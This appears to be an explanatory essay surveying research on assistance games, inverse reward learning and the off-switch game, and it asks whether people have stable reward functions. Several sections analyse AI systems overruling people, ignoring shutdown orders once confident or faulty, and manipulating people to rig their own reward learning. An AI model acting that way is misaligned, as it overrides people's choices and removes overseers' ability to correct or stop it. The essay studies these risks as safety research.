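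A robot could learn many of these assumptions from the way people talk about one another. For example, almost nobody would say that the woman in the café hates coffee and acts against her own preferences. Asking her would also help, but only because people share another assumption, that others usually mean what they say. Without that assumption, "I like coffee" is just more behaviour, which a perverse planner who hates coffee could also produce.

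Even looking inside a person's head would require assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in poker instead of folding. She may want to win money and think her cards are good, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but her decision procedure could show which is true, since in the first case she works out the odds from the cards and in the second she reads Bob's behaviour. But an observer would still have to know which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob.

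Shared judgement works best where people agree. It settles the coffee case, but the people who saw the trips to the donut shop split almost evenly. Studies have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. A robot that relied on these judgements would have to choose whose to use and when, and people disagree about some of the cases where it needs help.

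### A hidden fact or a missing one

The theorem assumes that a person has a reward function and shows that her behaviour does not determine which one, so it does not show that she has none. The coffee lover and the person who orders by rote behave identically, but only the coffee lover loses anything if the robot brings tea. Further evidence might tell them apart. But if Jane has no ranking of singing and space travel, even a perfect account of her planner would not uncover one.

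The theorem does not support the claim that people have reward functions either. Some pair can be found to fit any behaviour, so finding one that fits a person's behaviour is no evidence of what is in the person. The same is true of a reward function that can depend on any feature of the context.

A defender of a stable θ can therefore always attribute inconsistent choices to the planner, for example when people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. No experiment on choices can refute this defence unless we limit the mistakes a person could plausibly make. But the defence gets weaker as the list of mistakes grows. Once a person's biases explain nearly everything she does and her reward function explains almost nothing, her behaviour no longer gives us a reason to think she has a reward function.

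## What goes wrong if no reward parameter fits the person?

A person can be hard to help because she pursues her reward function badly, or because no single reward function describes what she wants. Researchers have made progress on the first problem, but their methods still assume that some reward parameter θ describes what she wants, and they define mistakes relative to it.

### A cook who makes mistakes

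Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a human and a robot who cook together. On each turn, each adds one ingredient or waits. The human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). The reward parameter θ is the recipe, and both players get a reward of 1 if they make the right dish and 0 otherwise.

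The original algorithm for solving such a game had to consider every rule the human might use to turn θ into an action. With four recipes and four possible actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 such rules at every step. Malik and colleagues noticed that most of this work is unnecessary because the human knows θ. For any plan the robot might follow, the algorithm can calculate each action's value to her and predict what she will do. In a small kitchen with three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to about a tenth of a second.

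The shortcut also removes the need for a perfectly rational human. The algorithm needs only the probability that she will take each action given its value to her, so it works if her choices follow the Boltzmann formula or any other known pattern of mistakes. In a test with four recipes, the human and robot made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time when she chose actions that taught the robot what she wanted, even if she sometimes made mistakes. When she cooked as though the robot weren't learning from her, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if she was rational and about 40 per cent if she wasn't.

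A person can teach a robot what she wants by acting in ways that let it rule out alternatives. If she wants soup, she adds tomatoes first, and if she wants a sandwich, she waits. Waiting doesn't help make the sandwich, but the robot can rule out soup because it knows she would have added tomatoes if she wanted it.

The algorithm calculates the value of each action from θ, the recipe the person wants, and only then allows for her mistakes. If she wants soup when she sees the tomatoes and a sandwich when she smells the bread, the algorithm has no fixed recipe to start from.

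### One office worker, two settings

In the paperclip example, suppose the office worker's θ, the weight she gives paperclips against staples, is 0.8 at the office and 0.2 at home, but the robot's designer gave it a single θ for both places.

| The robot makes | Worth to her at the office | Worth to her at home |
|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 72 | 18 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| 90 staples | 18 | 72 |

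The robot watches her at the office, estimates θ at about 0.8 and makes 90 paperclips, which is the right choice there. Then it helps her at home and makes another 90, which is the worst of its three options. A robot that had never watched her would have had an average estimate of 0.5 and made 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her in either place and would have been better for her at home.

More data from the office makes this worse. Suppose her choices follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and the robot knows this. After 100 choices at the office, it estimates θ at 0.8, with a margin of error of about 0.07. After 10,000 choices, the margin is about 0.007. That margin is accurate for her trade-off at the office, but the robot applies it to her trade-off everywhere.

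The extra confidence also makes the robot slower to correct itself. After 100 choices at the office, it would need to see about 67 choices at home, on average, before it stopped making 90 paperclips, and about 150 before it switched to staples. After 1,000 office choices, those numbers would rise to about 670 and 1,490. A robot this confident also has little reason to ask her a question or to let her stop it.

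If the robot sees her equally often in both places, it settles on a θ of 0.5 and makes 50 of each. That is a tolerable compromise, although 0.5 is not her trade-off in either place and a better-informed robot would earn her 72 in both. The problem is hard to detect from the totals. A person with a θ of 0.5 would make two paperclips, two staples and one of each equally often, while this woman makes them about 35, 35 and 30 per cent of the time. Separate records for the office and the home would show the difference clearly, but with a single θ the robot's belief depends only on the totals.

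### Which θ, or whether there is one

*The Specification Trap* argues that the robot in an assistance game can be unsure which utility function a person has, but not whether she has one. Whatever the worker does at home, the robot's probabilities for the possible values of θ still add up to one. The paper makes this argument in reply to the natural defence of assistance games, which is that they were designed for uncertainty, so a well-built robot should simply stay unsure.

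A designer might try to add "none of these" to the robot's list of possible values of θ. The designer would then have to make up a model of how someone without a θ behaves, so that the robot could infer whether "none of these" is correct. The designer would also have to make up a number for how good 90 paperclips are for someone who has no such numbers, because the robot would need one to choose an action.

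Checking the robot's predictions against the worker's choices from outside the game is more promising. A robot that is sure her reward parameter is 0.8 predicts that she will make two paperclips 54 per cent of the time, but at home she does so 16 per cent of the time. Twenty choices would usually be enough to reveal the mismatch. The designer would then know that the model is wrong, but not what the robot should do instead, and would find out only after the robot had begun helping her on the wrong basis.

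The paper also relies on Berlin's view of values, which not everyone accepts, but the distinction between which reward parameter fits a person and whether any does doesn't depend on it. The worker makes a good trade-off in each place, and the robot still goes wrong.

In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Stuart Armstrong argues that the game makes two false assumptions, that the human knows θ and that she is either rational or irrational in one specific way. These assumptions affect how the robot uses her answers. Suppose it asks the worker whether paperclips matter more to her than staples. She says yes, and says yes again when it asks if she is sure. She may have answered from the few cases that came to mind, in which case the robot should describe the documents she will be binding at home next month and ask again. But a robot that assumes she already knows θ has no reason to keep testing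 her answer against cases she hasn't considered.

### A true reward by definition

A robot that learns what a person wants might rig its own learning. In Armstrong's example, a robot is unsure whether a person wants cake or death and waits for her to say. Death is easier to supply, so the robot tricks or bribes her into saying "death". Rohin Shah has responded to the worry about rigged learning by pointing out that a CIRL game contains a true reward function by construction. Armstrong quotes and answers him in a blog post, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*.

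Bribing the person would be pointless in an assistance game. Nature draws the person's reward parameter θ before play begins, so a bribe cannot change it. A robot that reasons correctly also knows that a bribed answer is no evidence about θ. It may expect to learn something from a question, but it can't expect to push its beliefs in a direction it chooses.

Shah's point is correct about the game, but it doesn't show that a particular person fits the game's assumptions.

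A designer can try to ensure that some reward parameter fits the person by enlarging Θ, the set of possible parameters. For the office worker, each parameter could contain one weight for the office and another for home, so that one parameter fits her exactly. However long the robot has watched her at the office, its estimate of her home weight then starts at an average of 0.5. It makes 50 of each at home, and she gets a reward of 50 instead of 18. But this works only because the designer thought of the right two settings. If Θ allowed a separate weight for every possible setting, the robot could not use what it learned in one setting to infer her preferences in another.

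Armstrong argues that a larger Θ also makes manipulation possible again. Suppose a woman would refuse heroin if the robot asked her first, but would ask for more once the robot had given her some. A robot that assumes she knows her reward function has to find one that explains both answers. One candidate makes heroin bad for her if the robot asks first and good for her if it doesn't. To maximise that function, the robot gives her heroin without asking. Its reasoning follows the rules of probability, and the game's own standard does not count its behaviour as rigging.

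The general problem arises whenever the robot's action determines which of two reward functions the person will pursue. The robot will tend to choose whichever is easier to satisfy. Its choice also depends on an arbitrary scale, because multiplying all the rewards in one function by ten doesn't change what an optimal person does when pursuing it, but may change which function the robot leads her to pursue.

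Banning such conditional reward functions would exclude too much, because wanting food when hungry but not when full is a conditional reward too. A ban on changing people's tastes would also go too far. Armstrong imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most of us would let a robot persuade her to try one, but not force heroin on her. Nothing in the game distinguishes the two cases, so the designer has to decide which changes are acceptable.

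Shah replied that he had made a narrow point about rigging. He agreed that a complicated enough reward function can explain any behaviour, so a lot depends on the designer's choice of prior, and he called one of the problems in the post "a challenge that assistance games don't even come close to addressing". So Shah does not treat his own definition as evidence about people.

A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post asked how we can expect an AI to work out what someone wants if she can't do so herself. That is a fair objection to requiring the AI to find the right answer. But the robot in the worker's home would have done better than 18 if it had been less sure, even without the right answer.

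### How wrong can the model of the person be?

Perhaps no θ fits the person exactly, but one comes close enough. Several papers on misspecification instead assume that the person has a true reward function, and examine how far off the robot's estimate of it will be if its model of how she chooses is slightly wrong.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors about how a person chooses do no harm. A robot that assumes perfect choices can tolerate none. A robot that assumes Boltzmann choices can have the wrong β and still rank every course of action correctly. If it only needs to find the best course of action in the environment where it learned, it will succeed with anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best ones most often.

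*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if a robot is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about how her actions affect the world, its estimate of her rewards can be very far from the truth.

Suppose, for example, that the robot thinks each step's delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99 for the woman walking to the café, when the true figure is 0.98. If we add a reward of 990 for leaving home and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving the street, the robot calculates that they cancel, since 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0, and treats the rewards with and without this addition as interchangeable. But the addition is actually worth 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10 to her, as much as she gets from the coffee. Larger additions produce larger errors, and a robot that uses the wrong figure can't rule them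 out from her behaviour.

They also show that for the Boltzmann model, and for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, two people can behave almost identically and have opposite reward functions. With β = 1, someone who values coffee above tea by 0.01 orders it 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the reverse preference orders it 49.75 per cent of the time. A slight flaw in the robot's model is enough to make it mistake one for the other. The mistake does them almost no harm if they really care so little, but a robot that doesn't know β can't be sure that they do.

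Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they also prove a bad case. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the robot expects but whose θ is far from the robot's estimate. They construct this person by changing the robot's model only at the precise actions the robot observed. For example, she might have an enormous preference for actions in a tiny interval around an observed one, but only if her θ is close to zero. The interval is too narrow to affect her overall behaviour much, but it reverses what the robot should infer about θ from that action.

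Nobody expects to meet such a person, so Hong and colleagues add a condition that rules her out. Roughly, it requires that making an option more rewarding never leads someone to abandon it. Under this condition, the expected squared error in θ is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the robot's model, so a better model guarantees a tighter limit on the error in θ. They found simple navigation problems that break the condition, but in their experiments better models still went with smaller errors in θ.

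In one experiment, ten volunteers steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad, and the reward parameter θ was the pad's position. The volunteers tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the robot's model of the pilot more like the volunteers, its estimate of the pad's position steadily improved, and small errors in the model never produced a terrible estimate.

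Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two rewards can be very close as numbers but lead to opposite actions, such as rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for coffee. They also object to the assumption that only one reward function fits the data best.

The two groups mostly disagree about which reward functions to allow. Hong and colleagues get stable results when θ is a single number with an obvious meaning, such as the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate get instability when almost any reward function is possible, and they accept that ruling some out might help. The designer of an assistance game therefore faces a trade-off, because enlarging Θ makes it more likely to include a θ that fits the person but also makes the robot's estimate less stable.

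*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an explicit condition for "close enough". The demonstrator may be slightly mistaken about her goal, provided that one reward function near the true one explains her behaviour in every environment considered. A robot can then apply what it learned to a new environment and do about as well as she would. The office worker doesn't meet this condition, because no single weight explains her choices in both places. An estimate that is exactly right for one place is wrong by 0.6 for the other.

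### People who are still finding out what they like

A person may also have a θ without yet knowing it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this case. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, like a row of slot machines, whose average payoffs the player can learn only by trying them. In the assistive version, the human asks for an option, the robot chooses that one or another, and the human experiences the result. The robot sees only her requests, not how much she enjoys the results.

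If a person already knows what she likes and only slips now and then, a robot can help her by providing whatever she has asked for most often. If she is still learning, the same policy can keep her from discovering what she likes best. Suppose she knows that tea pleases her six mornings out of ten, but not that coffee would please her eight out of ten. Her first coffee happens to be bad, so she goes back to asking for tea, and the robot brings tea every morning from then on. A robot designed for someone who is still learning would bring coffee occasionally, less and less often as she gained experience, and then settle on whatever she asked for most. Chan and colleagues prove that this approach eventually finds the option she likes best if she most often asks for whatever has pleased her most so far.

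The test used simulated people who had 50 rounds to learn about four options, each of which paid 1 or 0. The table shows how much the robot's help added to the total reward.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot knows how she learns | Robot assumes she already knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes what has paid best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
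| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Leans towards options she is unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, a robot that ignored the fact that the person was still learning her own tastes was worse than no robot. Such a robot treats her experiments as mistakes and overrules them. For three of the five kinds of person, it also had a worse idea of her tastes after five choices than it started with.

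The person who switches after every loss learns badly on her own, but she was the easiest to help. Each request shows the robot exactly whether the last option pleased her, so the robot can learn for her which options are best. As in the kitchen example, informative behaviour helped the robot more than good behaviour did.

The bandit model drops the assumption that people know their own θ but still assumes that they have one. Each option's average payoff is the same on every round, regardless of what the person has tried before or where she is. The model could describe someone discovering that she likes bitter beer, but not someone who comes to like it by drinking it, or the worker whose trade-offs differ between office and home.

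In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Lawrence Chan later judged the work's main contribution to be the proof that ignoring a person's learning can do lasting harm. Chan also thought the setting may have been too simple to be interesting, and that the paper gave little idea of how to use the insight in practice. Its robots were neural networks trained on simulated people, which avoided the hard problem of describing how real people learn. The more recent work by Abdel Sadek and colleagues makes weaker assumptions about how the person learns.

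Chan thinks almost nobody in AI safety built on the paper, mainly because assistance games were too hard to apply to large models. By 2022, developers had settled on the cruder method of training AI systems with reward models, which has no human acting alongside the machine and does not account for raters who are still working out what they prefer.

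## Are approximately rational people enough for the safety benefits?

A robot with a wrong estimate of θ does less damage if the person can stop it. The main safety argument for assistance games is that a robot unsure of θ has an incentive to let her stop it, because her decision to do so is evidence of what she wants. This argument comes from a simple model in which she always knows whether an action is good for her. Researchers have since studied how well the argument holds when she makes mistakes, but they mostly assume that she has a true θ to be mistaken about.

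### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot with three choices. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action when U is +10 and stops it when U is −10, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average.

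The general proof works the same way. A rational person allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. The average of that larger number cannot be below the average of U or below 0, so waiting is never worse on average than acting or switching off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives any probability to the action being good and any to its being bad, even if it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

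A robot that is certain of U learns nothing by waiting for a person to decide. It loses nothing by waiting if the person is perfectly rational, but it does better not to wait if the person might err.

### How reliable the person has to be

Now suppose she judges the action correctly with probability q, whether it is good or bad. The robot gets +10 when the action is good and she allows it, which has probability 0.7q. It gets −10 when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake, which has probability 0.3(1 − q). Waiting is therefore worth 7q − 3(1 − q) = 10q − 3. Waiting is better than acting at once, which is worth 4, only if q is above 0.7. At q = 0.9 waiting is worth 6. At q = 0.6 it is worth only 3, so the robot does better to act without waiting for her.

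Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. Suppose the action is good with probability p, and is then worth a gain G, and otherwise causes a loss L. Their formula for the value of waiting implies that it beats acting if

(1 − p) × L × (share of bad actions she stops) > p × G × (share of good actions she stops)

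The left side is the loss she prevents, and the right side is the gain she blocks. If the gain and loss are the same size and she is equally reliable about both, the condition reduces to q > p, which means her reliability must exceed the robot's confidence.

| Chance the action is good | Worth if good | Worth if bad | How often she must be right for waiting to beat acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +10 | −10 | more than 70% |
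| 95% | +10 | −10 | more than 95% |
| 95% | +10 | −100 | more than about 66% |
| 99.9% | +10 | −100 | more than about 99% |

A bigger possible loss lowers the standard she has to meet, and a more confident robot raises it.

The standard can be very high in ordinary cases. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are misleading, the robot does better to book without asking. An answer might mislead the robot because it mishears her, she lies, or she deceives herself about what she wants.

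Neth also distinguishes between learning from an answer and deferring to it. If 2 per cent of Alice's answers are misleading, the robot loses nothing by hearing her answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. The theorem about free information gives the robot a reason to listen to Alice but not to treat her answer as binding.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did allow for human error, using Boltzmann rationality, under which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. With β = 0.1, a person judges an action worth +10 or −10 correctly 73 per cent of the time, and one worth +100 or −100 more than 99.99 per cent of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they find that

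advantage of waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

The average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with its worth is s, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's own best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge. The second is the loss her interventions would cause if they were random.

The Boltzmann formula assumes that people are reliable when the stakes are high, but sometimes they aren't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that learns a person's preferences from data. If she is prone to error, the robot has a reason to wait for her decision only if it is uncertain about her preferences and her answers are informative enough.

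### Why deference fades

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a person's orders over many decisions. At each step, the robot either follows the order or does something else. It treats her orders as evidence about θ, here a list of weights on the features of each action. The paper proves that a robot acting on its average estimate of θ does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys, and does better if she sometimes makes mistakes.

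In their simulations, the person chose among ten actions with ten features each. As the robot learned her preferences, it obeyed less and less, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. The robot learned more slowly from a more error-prone person, but it eventually gained more by disobeying her.

As the robot in the off-switch game learns, it becomes more certain, and the reliability it requires of the human before it will defer to her approaches 100 per cent. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. They argue that uncertainty about θ makes a robot accept correction only until it has learned what it can, and a capable robot may learn quickly. A robot that foresees this also has less reason to accept correction in the meantime, since it expects to serve the human better once it has learned more.

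Defenders reply that a robot that has learned the right θ helps the person by ignoring her mistaken orders. That is correct, so the objection matters only if the robot can become confident in a wrong θ. This can happen if no θ fits her, as when the office worker's robot became confident in her office trade-off and applied it at home. The robot then stops accepting correction while she still needs to correct it.

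A designer could keep the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this by simulating a robot that got a noisy signal of what each customer wanted. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the quality of the signal. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

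### When the robot's model is wrong

Milli and colleagues also gave the robot wrong models of the person. When the model left out features she cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included extra features that she didn't care about, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that designers should err towards including too many features. This helps with deference but makes the estimate of θ less stable.

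They propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order were its only evidence. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably too simple, and it should keep obeying. The test improved results for robots with missing features. But it checks each order separately, so the office worker would pass, because each of the worker's orders is the best one for some θ even though no single θ explains them all.

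Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how a simple programming error can remove a robot's incentive to accept correction. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, with both values equally likely. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1.

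The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ. In the 5 per cent of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, she loses 50, which lowers her average result by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so her average is negative whatever orders she gives. Letting her order a shutdown before the harm doesn't help, because the robot calculates that the action is good for either value of θ and treats the order as a mistake. This amounts to setting the chance of harm to zero in the condition above.

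If the robot instead has a built-in rule to obey shutdown orders regardless of its calculations, she can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it ignores her, which gives her an average result of 0.9. Carey objects that the earlier theorems assume the robot's beliefs are sound, whereas people need an off switch most when something in the robot has gone wrong. Carey recommends a small, separately checked shutdown module that would work even if the rest of the design contained errors.

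Neth also points out that once people can give misleading answers, whether the robot defers depends on its prior beliefs about their preferences. The off-switch game appeals to designers because they can't write down the right reward function, but the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down.

Even a perfectly rational person can fail to correct a robot that starts with the wrong belief. In an example from Lazarski and Fisac, a human and a robot each add one block to a half-built shape. The shape she wants needs both blocks at the side, while the alternative needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order. Suppose the robot starts out 80 per cent sure that she wants the alternative. She puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted the alternative would do that half the time, so the robot is still 67 per cent sure, puts its own block on top and completes the wrong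 shape. If she had started on top, the robot would have become more confident in the wrong shape. She can't prevent the mistake if the robot's initial confidence in the wrong shape is above two thirds.

Their solution is a robot that treats her action as a message. She could have shown that she wanted one shape by starting on top, so when she starts at the side, the robot infers that she wants the other. This robot is correctable from any starting belief, but the proof requires an almost perfectly rational human, a list of possible goals that includes hers, and a game in which sending the message carries no penalty.

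### What each side knows, and what asking costs

A person who knows θ may still misjudge an action if she lacks other facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

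| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she does best by stopping it when she has the old version and allowing it when she has the new one, which is worth 1 on average. The pair can raise that average to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code at once, where the worst result is −1, and waits only with new code, which could crash her computer. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that already knows everything the human knows never needs to wait. They also show that giving the human more information can make the best assistant wait less often.

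Asking also takes time and attention. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a game in which both sides have private information, and asking and checking each carry a penalty. An assistant should ask only if the expected benefit of correction exceeds the two penalties combined. If it asks only in cases it knows to be risky, the person can infer the risk from the request. If it asks every time, she learns nothing from the request and has to make one decision for safe and risky cases alike.

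Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, found that deference also weakens when the game has many rounds. A robot that has had one proposal rejected may still have better ones to offer, so it prefers pausing to shutting down. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "stop" fixes this if she is rational, because "stop" then means that no other proposal is worth hearing. If she says "stop" by mistake 10 per cent of the time, the robot may again have a reason to disregard it. In their examples, the robot usually responds by pausing or seeking more information, and is unlikely to carry out the plan she rejected. They think this caution might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. A reader replied that a wrong model of the person matters more than human error, since a robot that knew exactly how she errs could allow for it.

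*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists conditions under which a robot in an assistance game will follow shutdown requests. One is that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

### Being right without a θ

The robot needs a value for q to use any of these conditions, and q is hard to estimate even if the person has a θ. She stops the robot when she wrongly rejects a good action or rightly rejects a bad one, so the probability that she stops it is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. If 70 per cent of the robot's proposals are good and she is right 90 per cent of the time, she stops 34 per cent of them. She also stops 34 per cent if 90 per cent are good and she is right 70 per cent of the time. With equal gains and losses, the robot should wait for her in the first situation and act without her in the second, but it can't distinguish them by counting her vetoes.

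If a person has no θ, there may be no correct value of q to find. Wängberg and colleagues define a correct decision as the one that maximises her utility function, which she knows by definition. They name inconsistent preferences as one reason people decide wrongly, but their model still assumes that an error-prone person has a utility function, because it treats her as a rational person who sometimes maximises the reverse of it.

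Suppose a robot proposes to swap the student's safe bet for the long shot, and he refuses. This is the student who always chose the safe bet but always put a higher price on the long shot. His refusal is right every time if the designer judges it by his choices, so q is 1 and the robot should wait for his answer, but it is wrong every time if the designer judges it by his prices, so q is 0 and the robot should make the swap without asking. Whether the robot defers depends on which standard the designer chooses, and the student's behaviour does not favour either one.

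Jane, by contrast, has no ranking of singing and space travel. If a robot keeps proposing singing lessons, she may accept on some days and refuse on others. A robot that assumes she has a θ will conclude that she is right about half the time. For an action like the one in the first example, it would value waiting at 10 × 0.5 − 3 = 2 and acting at 4, so it would decide for her. But her answers are inconsistent because she has no settled preference, and the robot's estimate of that preference is no more accurate than her answers. The robot would therefore defer less in the cases where it has the least basis for overruling her.

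Jane's refusal is a good reason for the robot to wait, whether or not it is accurate, because the decision is hers. The off-switch game leaves this reason out, since her answer matters there only as evidence about θ. A designer who accepts this reason has to build in deference separately, as with Carey's shutdown rule. *The Oversight Game* (2025) is a step in this direction. It extends the off-switch game to many situations, and the robot's incentive to ask comes from the rewards it receives in training instead of from uncertainty about the person's true reward function.

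### Vetoes on clear harms

Defenders of assistance games can reply that the person only needs to stop the robot when it is about to do something plainly bad, and that people are much more consistent about such cases than about fine comparisons. In the kidney study, participants rarely changed their answers on the questions where nearly everyone agreed. Someone with gaps in her preferences can also be right about a clear harm. Jane can't rank her two careers, but she would rank either above bankruptcy however she filled the gap.

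The incentives partly support this reply. Suppose the robot is 99.9 per cent sure that an action is worth +10 and gives a 0.1 per cent chance to its being worth −100. A person who catches 90 per cent of the harms prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.9 × 100 = 0.09. The robot does better to wait for her decision as long as she wrongly blocks fewer than about 0.9 per cent of good actions. Even a person who matches her usual answer 99 per cent of the time may fall just short of this standard. If the possible harm is −5,000, the robot should wait even if she blocks as many as 45 per cent of good actions. So the robot's incentive to accept a veto is strongest when the possible harm is severe and the person rarely blocks good actions.

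*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also narrows what designers should ask for by defining the problem relative to specified circumstances, because the desirable response to a shutdown request may differ between situations. The specified circumstances could be cases of clear harm, but someone has to decide which cases count. If the robot decides, the answer again depends on its model of the person. If the designer decides in advance, the robot's deference no longer depends on what it infers about θ.

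The robot also has to give the harm some probability. If it gives the loss of 5,000 a probability of one in a million, it should wait only if she wrongly blocks fewer than about one good action in 2,000. Carey's faulty robot gave the harm zero probability, so no degree of human reliability would have given it a reason to wait.

People's judgments can also be consistent but wrong. The kidney study measured only whether people agreed with their own earlier answers, on cases described in a few facts. A person reviewing a long plan may approve a serious harm every time because she can't see it, like the toddler in the car. As in the file example, this can happen to a rational adult who lacks one fact.

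Vetoes on clear harms also don't prevent smaller losses. They could stop a robot from emptying someone's savings account, but not from investing her money with slightly more risk than she would like for thirty years.

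## Would people's preferences become coherent on reflection?

A defender of assistance games can accept most of this evidence and still keep the reward parameter θ by taking it to describe what a person would want after thinking carefully and knowing the facts, rather than what she chooses today. Philosophers call these idealized preferences. The student who chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot would presumably change one of his answers if someone pointed out the conflict, and on this view the robot should serve the preference he ends up with. The defence works only if reflection makes people coherent, and it is much simpler if a person would reach the same preferences however she reflected.

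### Versions of the idea

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped to develop assistance games, proposed them to a general audience in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sums up the proposal in three principles: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Wright's *Humanity Compatible* (2023) explains that these are preferences over complete future lives. *Human Compatible* asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a life she might lead in enough detail to feel real, and then saying which she prefers, if either.

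Nobody can watch films of the lives they might lead, so a preference between such films is already a claim about what someone would choose in conditions that never arise. But Russell does not want machines to improve anyone's values. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* reprints a passage from Russell's book where he rejects giving machines "a single, idealized value system". He wants them to predict, separately for each person, which life that person would prefer, and to treat the predictions as uncertain and incomplete.

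Russell treats irrationality as something that keeps people from acting on their preferences. His example is the Go champion Lee Sedol, who made losing moves against the program AlphaGo in 2016 because his foresight was limited, not because he wanted to lose. Russell also allows for people who don't know their own preferences, such as someone who has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. In both cases there is a fact about the person's preferences for the robot to discover. Jane is a harder case because she has no ranking of singing and space travel. Watching the two films might settle the matter, either by telling her something she didn't know or by giving her a new preference.

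Philosophers and economists have offered more demanding versions. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton asked what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want for his actual self. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated, and a version of him who knew would want him to drink clear fluids instead.

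These definitions can give different answers. Suppose a woman enjoys cheap wine but would find it undrinkable if she knew everything a wine expert knows. Her true preference is for expensive wine under Harsanyi's definition, but under Railton's it might well be for the cheap wine, because the expert version of her could want her to go on enjoying it.

In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity as a whole and called it coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would do so only where their extrapolated wishes agreed and it could predict them with some confidence.

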